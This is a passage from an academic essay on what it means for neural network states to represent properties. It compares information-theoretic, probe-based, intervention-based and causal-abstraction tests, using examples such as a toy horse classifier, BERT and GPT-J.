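Martínez compares this with a world that contains two natural kinds, for instance two predators, each present half the time. Each kind has five properties. One is present exactly when the kind is, and each of the other four matches the kind's presence or absence 95 per cent of the time. Describing all ten properties perfectly takes about 4.3 bits. With 2 bits, one per kind, the encoder can report whether most of each kind's properties are present, and the decoder can fill in all five or none. This reduces the error from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent, and removing the rest takes another 2.3 bits. The curve bends sharply at 2 bits, which Martínez calls a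 sweet spot.

On his proposal, a signal is a representation if the curve has such a bend and the signal belongs to an encoding and decoding scheme that operates near the bend. An encoder that relied on a single variable property of each kind would have an error rate of nearly 7 per cent with the same 2 bits, so it would not meet the second condition.

The way properties cluster in the world determines where the curve bends, so researchers don't have to choose the position. But the curve also depends on which errors count. If an animal responds to only one property of a predator, the bend disappears, as in the coin toss. If the horse classifier outputs only "horse" or "no horse" and the distortion is the share of wrong labels, there is also no bend, so by this test the horse unit represents nothing.

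Martínez (2025), in *The information-processing perspective on representation*, accepts that any system would be efficient by some distortion measure if the measure could be chosen freely. He ties the measure to what natural selection or reinforcement shaped the system to do, which makes his theory a version of teleosemantics. He also adds a third quantity to minimize, the complexity of the encoder and decoder, and looks for signals that trade off all three efficiently, as minimum-description-length codes do. The many efficient trade-offs form a surface, and a system can be nearer to it or further from it.

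### Where a threshold could go

A simple rule would require a state to carry some minimum number of bits about a property to represent it. The horse unit carries roughly 0.02 bits about whether a picture is dark, and we would presumably want the rule to exclude darkness from what the unit represents. But a property that holds for 1 image in 1,000 has an entropy of only 0.011 bits. A perfect detector of that property would carry only 0.011 bits about it, so any threshold that excluded darkness would exclude the detected property too.

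Dividing by the entropy fixes this. Hou and Sachan (2021), in *Bird's Eye*, had the same problem when they compared BERT's information about syntax trees with its information about graphs of meaning, because the two have different entropies. They scaled each estimate so that an unrelated random variable scores 0 and the graph itself scores 1. The perfect detector would score 1 on such a scale. Someone still has to choose what share of the entropy is enough, and with usable information the share depends on the probe, as it did for the exclusive-or of units A and B.

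A limit on the probe's loss has the opposite problem with rare properties. If the average loss must be below 0.1 bits, a probe that ignores the activations and always gives the 1-in-1,000 property a probability of 0.001 passes easily. The result also depends on the amount of training data. In the constructed example, neither layer passes after 100 training images, only layer A passes after 200, and both pass after 400. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) turns this into a measure by fixing the loss and counting the examples a probe needs to reach it. The ranking can depend on the chosen loss, because a probe may quickly learn a rough rule from a layer but never an accurate one.

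The threshold could instead be a gain over a baseline, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline chosen. In Voita and Titov's second experiment, the online code for parts of speech took 462 kilobits from layer 0, 294 from the randomised first layer and 192 from the trained one. Even the randomised layer gains 168 kilobits over layer 0, simply because its vectors mix in the surrounding words, and the trained layer gains another 102 over the randomised one. The choice of code can matter too. For coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the trained second layer took 10 kilobits less than its random counterpart with the online code but 2.5 more with the variational code.

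Researchers also report compression, the uniform codelength divided by the actual one. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses this score to compare languages with datasets of different sizes, and calls it "a strictly relative metric". *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) inverts the ratio, so a high score in one paper corresponds to a low score in the other. Compression still depends on dataset size. Layer A's compression is 1.7 after 200 labels and 5.9 after 800. If the probes got no better after that, compression would approach 69 for both layers as more labels were added, because the extra bits used early in learning would become a negligible share of the total. Unequal class frequencies also raise compression. If only a tenth of the images show horses, knowing that proportion compresses the labels about twofold without any activations.

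A control can guard against some of this. For example, we might require the code for control labels to be at least twice as long as the code for real ones. ELMo's layer 0 fails that test and its other two layers pass. With much more text and a fixed vocabulary, layer 0 would do worse. Once a probe has memorised the control labels, further examples add almost nothing to their code, whereas ambiguous words keep lengthening the code for the real labels. The control code would eventually be shorter than the real one. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) sets the stricter standard that a selective probe should not compress the control labels at all. No layer of ELMo meets it with word-based control labels, since even on layer 2 their code is seven times shorter than the uniform code.

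### Representing by degrees

Any information at all and Dretske's certainty are the two points on the scale that do not seem arbitrary, but as a threshold, either would let a whole layer represent every detail of the image. The bend in a rate-distortion curve is the best candidate between them. But the bend becomes gentler as the properties of each kind become less closely linked, and Martínez's two conditions don't specify how sharp it has to be.

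It may be better to stop looking for a threshold and say that representation comes in degrees, just as we use "tall" without setting a minimum height. A researcher could then state the probe and dataset and report that encoding tense takes 0.1 bits per word given one layer's activations and 0.4 given another's, without arguing about which layer "really" represents tense.

One objection is that correctness doesn't seem to come in degrees. When a cow activates the horse unit, the unit either misrepresents the cow or it doesn't. But codelength could measure how well a state represents something, which can be a matter of degree even if what it represents is not. A portrait, for example, can be a poor likeness and still be a portrait of a particular person. Something other than codelength would then have to determine what the state represents.

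### Two contents that both pass

The horse unit shows how little a threshold helps to determine content. The table gives each measure for the original 1,000 images. The probe's only input is whether the unit is on, and the probe has learned the true proportions.

| Measure | Horse | Horse or cow at night |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 62% | 69% |
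| Average loss (bits per image) | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Compression against a uniform code | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Compression against known proportions | 2.7 | 3.2 |

Both contents pass any moderate threshold. A threshold of 65 per cent of the uncertainty would leave only *horse or cow at night*, and a compression of 5.5 against the uniform code would leave only *horse*, but the only reason to choose either number is the result it gives. The description length of the probe doesn't separate the two contents either, because in both cases the probe needs only two probabilities, one for when the unit is on and one for when it is off. *Image that turns this unit on* still scores better than both contents on every measure.

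An obvious reply is to favor simpler or more natural properties. The philosopher David Lewis held that only an elite minority of classes, those that match real divisions in nature, are eligible to be referred to by words. Theodore Sider calls this idea reference magnetism. *Horse* looks eligible, but *horse or cow at night* does not. Martínez argues that this preference is itself informational, because natural kinds are clusters of properties that occur together, and these clusters produce the bends in his curves.

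His account does allow the unit to be wrong. Suppose later layers have to reconstruct several features that horses have and cows lack, such as a mane and a long face. Three quarters of the images that turn the unit on show horses, so the best single guess is the full set of horse features. That guess is wrong for all 30 cows, and it seems fair to say that the network took them for horses. But if the unit turned on for 9 horses and 300 cows, the best guess would be the features of a cow. And if the network only had to warn drivers about large animals, the relevant features would be ones that horses and cows share.

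Simplicity depends on how we measure it. "Horse" is shorter than "horse or cow at night" in English, but another language could have one short word for the wider category and need a phrase for horses. Measuring simplicity by the computation the network needs avoids this dependence on language, but it favours the wrong candidate, *image that turns this unit on*. The network already computes that, while it would need extra units to tell horses from cows in the dark.

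Requiring the represented property to be natural also leaves several plausible candidates. Having a horse-shaped outline is a simple visual property, and being a horse is membership in a biological kind. If the two always occur together in the images, their codelengths are equal whatever the layer, probe or dataset size.

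## Whether the network uses the information

Mutual information, probe accuracy and codelength depend only on a layer's activations and the labels. Deleting all the later layers would change none of these figures, although the network could no longer use the information. To find out whether a network uses the information in a layer, a researcher has to change the activations and see how the output changes.

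Harding makes the network's use of information part of the test for representation. She proposes three criteria: the activations carry information about a property (Information), the network uses that information (Use), and the activations can misrepresent the property (Misrepresentation). She presents these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition, and turns each into an experiment. The experiment for Information is an ordinary probe whose average loss on held-out activations must be below some threshold.

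### Removing one piece of information

To test for Use, the researcher makes an activation vector less informative about the property and checks whether the network performs worse. Nobody knows how the later layers extract the property, because they process many properties at once and have no separate step for this one. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for those layers, considering every successful probe that is a plausible model of what they do. Deciding which probes are plausible raises the same questions as choosing a predictive family for usable information. She suggests that the probes be linear and no larger than necessary.

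An intervention *a* meets her "ablate" condition if, for every such probe g,

H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s))),

where H is the entropy of the probe's prediction. If even one plausible probe remained as certain as before, the later layers might still be reading the property in the same way as that probe. In practice, a researcher can only train several probes and treat them as a sample.

The intervention should also leave the other information in the vector unchanged. In one of Harding's examples, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher reduces the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. But if the change also disrupted the information about sentence structure, the preference may have disappeared because BERT could no longer identify the subject. Harding's "control" condition therefore requires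 probes for other properties to give nearly the same predictions as before. Researchers can't probe for every other property, so they have to choose those that feature in rival explanations.

A drop in performance is evidence that the network uses the information only if the errors are of the kind that losing the information would cause. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If the intervention changes this to 50 per cent each, the model was probably using the number of the subject. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent of the time and "were" 1 per cent, its performance may be worse, but it still gets the number right.

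An unchanged output is harder to interpret because the network may have a backup route to the same information. Later layers may also compensate for the intervention, which is more likely when there are more of them.

### Taking "waltzes" for a verb

The test for Misrepresentation changes which label the later layers act on. In Harding's example, BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", supposedly because it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. Suppose, for simplicity, that noun and verb are the only labels, and that every plausible probe gives "verb" a probability of 0.9. The table shows two possible interventions on the activation vector. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label, "noun", and the probe's prediction.

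| Intervention | Probability of "noun" | Probe's uncertainty (bits) | Divergence from the true label (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| Ablate | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

A "modify" intervention moves every plausible probe's prediction towards a label the researcher chooses, without changing other properties. A "correct" intervention uses the true label. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the activation had misrepresented "waltzes". If the probability doesn't change, the explanation fails for this layer, even though every probe had predicted "verb".

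Harding objects that copying in the activation for "waltzes" from another sentence, such as "The waltzes were long," assumes what the researcher wants to find out, because BERT may have misrepresented the word there too. Another method is to adjust the vector in small steps that lower a probe's loss for the label "noun". Harding suggests penalizing any step that shifts the predictions of probes for other properties.

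*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts the three criteria but changes the last one. In its version, the researcher patches information about a property from one input's activations into those of an input that lacks the property. The property is misrepresentable if this predictably makes the model more likely to treat the second input as having it. Switching the horse unit on for a picture of an empty street would meet this criterion if the network then answered "horse".

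Their test is easier to run than Harding's because the researcher creates the error instead of looking for one. But it does not show which of the network's unaltered activations are errors. If a researcher switches the horse unit on for an empty street, the activation is wrong whether the unit means *horse* or *horse or cow at night*, so the result does not show whether the unit's activations for the 30 cows are errors. In Harding's test, the researcher turns the unit off for those cows and checks whether the output improves.

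### Information that makes no difference

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues published amnesic probing, an early method for testing whether a network uses the information a probe finds. As Harding describes it, the researcher trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses from every activation vector, and repeats this with new probes until no linear probe succeeds. The researcher then compares the effect of these removals on the network's output with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. That year, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues also reported that models can encode a linguistic property well enough for a probe to find it even when the training task does not require it.

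Amnesic probing only approximates Harding's "ablate" intervention. A nonlinear probe may still recover the property afterwards, so later layers might too. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property. The method can also remove too much, because deleting one probe's direction changes the output of any other linear probe whose direction isn't at right angles to it. This makes a changed output weak evidence that the network uses this property in particular.

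Recent experiments have found the same gap between what probes can decode and what affects the output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that process balanced brackets, such as "([])", where researchers can calculate every relevant variable exactly. Early in training, linear probes could decode nesting depth, distances within the nested structure, and which bracket was the most recently opened. Depth and distance remained decodable on inputs unlike the training data, but removing the directions that the probes used to decode them had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. This makes sense, because a model can choose the right kind of closing bracket from the last opened bracket, without counting how many are open. A backup route that compensates for the removal could also explain the result, although the same pattern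 appeared in sentences built from templates.

Vectors can also affect a network's answer when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects, focusing on the vectors for the parts of the image that showed the objects. In the middle layers, replacing these vectors with ones from another run changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. They may carry an intermediate signal that later layers turn into a count. An intervention alone therefore shows that a vector affects the answer, but not what information it carries. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the equivalent vectors, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

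Even a single successful probe can read both information the network uses and information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched a probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing the features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's output much more than removing the same number of random features or features that ranked highly only on the probe list. The model's text stayed coherent throughout, so general damage does not explain the difference.

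*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison with models that identify the emotion in a recording. It divides the activations into the part that the model's output step reads and a remainder from which a probe can still decode emotion, then replaces each part with its equivalent from a matched "donor" recording. Replacing the part that the output step reads made answers follow the donor's emotion significantly more often in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. Replacing the remainder had much less influence. When the test was repeated at eight layers for one combination, the remainder had its greatest influence in the middle of the model, so the same kind of information may matter at one depth and hardly at all at another.

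When a probe can decode a property at every layer, its accuracy does not indicate where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. A probe that read all 4,096 dimensions of a layer told two kinds of task apart with perfect accuracy at each of the 32 layers, but single-layer interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to the direction used for those interventions narrowed the search to the first half of the model. It did not pick out layer 5 or indicate whether an intervention would succeed.

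Most of these studies use narrow tasks with easily checked answers. They show that a network can carry decodable information without using it, but not how much of this information goes unused when a large model does ordinary work.

### Causes and effects of a state

Chalmers describes a parallel divide in philosophy. On information-based theories, what a state represents depends on what causes it, so a neuron represents an edge because it fires when an edge is in view. On use-based theories, what a state represents depends on what it causes, so if amplifying a direction makes a model talk about cats or seek them out, that is some evidence that the direction represents cats.

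Chalmers notes that few people think either information-based or use-based theories are complete. Information-based theories seem to work well for perception, but less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy, which have no characteristic look or sound for a state to correlate with. Use-based theories handle these concepts better, but they often leave the content indeterminate. For example, a unit that makes a classifier answer "horse" has the same effect whether it represents horses or horse-shaped outlines. More and more theories therefore combine information and use.

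Methods that rely almost wholly on use have a similar weakness. Chalmers discusses work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who found a middle layer of the language model GPT-J that seemed crucial for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they edited that layer, the model answered "Rome" and produced advice to fly there to see the tower. Yet it did not reliably name the Eiffel Tower when prompted about a tower in Rome. Chalmers doubts that the method found a robust representation of the fact, because the effect depended so much on the wording.

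He finds the case stronger when the two kinds of evidence agree, as they did for Othello-GPT. Researchers used a probe to find the activity pattern for a black piece on one square, then changed it to the pattern for a white piece. The model then made moves that suited a white piece there. Williams and colleagues describe how research on truth probes also came to combine both kinds of evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann had argued that a state must drive appropriate behaviour before it counts as a belief. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets and used interventions to check that the directions they found affected the model's outputs.

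### A mapping that fits any algorithm

Interventions would be much weaker evidence if researchers could always find one with the predicted effect by searching hard enough. This worry applies to causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for interpretability research. In this framework, a network implements an algorithm if changes to the network's activations have the same effects as corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables.

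Consider the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a good model completes with "Juana". A simple algorithm could first record whether the person introduced first or second is the giver, and then name the other person. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new set of numbers, and assign some of these numbers to the algorithm's variable.
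2. Run the network on the prompt and on another one in which the giver is the person introduced first.
3. Copy the assigned numbers from the second run into the first, convert the result back into activations, and let the later layers finish.
4. Check whether the network now answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would if someone changed its variable in the same way.

The share of cases in which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

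Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is trivial if the map can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Every layer is injective.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
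- The network solves the task.

The result seems to hold because every input is assumed to have its own activations, so an unlimited map can treat each input separately. After a swap, the map can convert the new combination of numbers into an activation vector that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as an overly powerful probe can learn the task itself.

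The theorem's last assumption excludes untrained networks that cannot do the task, so Sutter and colleagues' evidence about them comes from experiments. In one, small networks judged whether two pairs of vectors were either both matched or both unmatched. With linear maps, the third layer of a trained network fitted the proposed algorithms much worse than earlier layers did, but with flexible nonlinear maps, all the layers fitted almost perfectly. The most flexible map also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network. However, one algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with every map, probably because even the nonlinear map was too small.

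The results for language models are more striking. The test with the sentences about givers covered four Pythia models, which have between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the two largest had learned the task, yet nonlinear maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained versions of all four. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly from the start. A linear map came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained. These scores come from held-out examples, so the maps had not just memorised the training cases.

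This last comparison supports allowing only linear maps, but that remedy assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly, and they sometimes don't. Another remedy is to take the map's complexity into account. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps succeeded as training progressed, so we can learn something about the network from how complex a map must be to fit well. But they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they compare this problem to the unsettled debate over how powerful a probe should be.

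A researcher can also require the map to work on new kinds of input. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't imply that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that the map would work on inputs outside that data. Sutter and colleagues call this perfect map a form of extreme overfitting. Another useful check is to run the same search on an untrained network, because a map that succeeds equally well there is not evidence of what training produced.

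The theorem doesn't undermine interventions that involve no search for a map. If a researcher switches off the horse unit and the network stops answering "horse", no flexible function could have produced that effect. But networks often spread a variable across many units, and testing single units would miss it. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the original units, with no mapping, generally gave the worst fit.

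Harding's tests also need a restriction, because if every probe were allowed, no information would ever count as used. This is the opposite of the problem with unlimited alignment maps, which let almost every algorithm pass. An unlimited set of probes includes one that gives the correct output for every original activation vector and assigns probability 1 to its output for every possible vector. No intervention can make that probe's output less certain, so nothing could meet the "ablate" condition. The tests therefore depend on identifying which probes are plausible stand-ins for the later layers, which Harding regards as an open problem.

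### Who sets the task

Even with the right probes, Harding's test for error requires a standard for better and worse outputs, which comes from the task the researcher stipulates. Suppose the horse classifier answers "yes" whenever the horse unit is on. One researcher takes its task to be identifying horses, and another takes it to be warning drivers about large animals. The 850 other images contain no large animals. The table shows the number of right answers out of 1,000 before and after each researcher corrects the unit.

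| Intervention on the unit | Right answers, identifying horses | Right answers, warning about animals |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 960 | 970 |
| Turn it on for exactly the horses | 1,000 | 950 |
| Turn it on for exactly the horses and night cows | 950 | 1,000 |

The 30 responses to cows are errors on one task and correct on the other, as with the two stages of training. But here the verdicts differ without any retraining, only because the researchers chose different tasks.

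Harding accepts that her notion of representation is relative to a task. She stipulates the task to avoid settling whether a model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. Even if someone proved that they do, she argues, researchers would still need a way to find out which properties a model represents. If someone proved that they don't, researchers would still need to explain why talk of representations is so useful. The choice of task is also less arbitrary for a network trained on one objective than for an animal. BERT had been further trained to judge grammaticality, so it is reasonable to count its rejection of the sentence about waltzes as a failure.

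Williams and colleagues defend a similar pluralism about how to divide a network into parts, arguing that the best division may depend on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that what counts as a good explanation depends partly on the interpreter's goals, but they also hold that a trained network contains a unique underlying explanation of its own behaviour. If they are right, there should be a fact about what the network's states stand for that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of task. The three criteria as stated don't establish that fact, because a model can "mistake" one input for another only by some standard.

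The objection to stipulating a network's task is that it doesn't make the error the network's own. We can stipulate that a stone's task is to roll straight downhill and call every bounce a failure, but the stone has made no error. Harding's other requirements exclude the stone, because it has no internal state carrying information that it uses to stay on course. But they don't determine which task a network has. Chalmers makes a related point, that the possibility of misrepresentation seems more like a condition any adequate theory of content must meet than a principle for determining content. To make the error the network's own, a theory would have to derive the task from the network itself, as Shea does from its history of selection or learning.

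In another of Harding's invented examples, whether a state counts as an error depends on the network's task. Given the sentence "The doctor told the patient she was unwell", GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, answers that the patient was unwell. When "he" replaces "she", it answers that the doctor was. A researcher suspects that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male. Suppose an intervention evens out both the probes' predictions of the doctor's sex and GPT-3's answers. If the task is to report only what the sentence settles, the original state was an error, because the sentence doesn't give the doctor's sex. But if the task is to predict text, and most doctors in the training text were men, the intervention would make the model's predictions worse, and the original state was functioning correctly.
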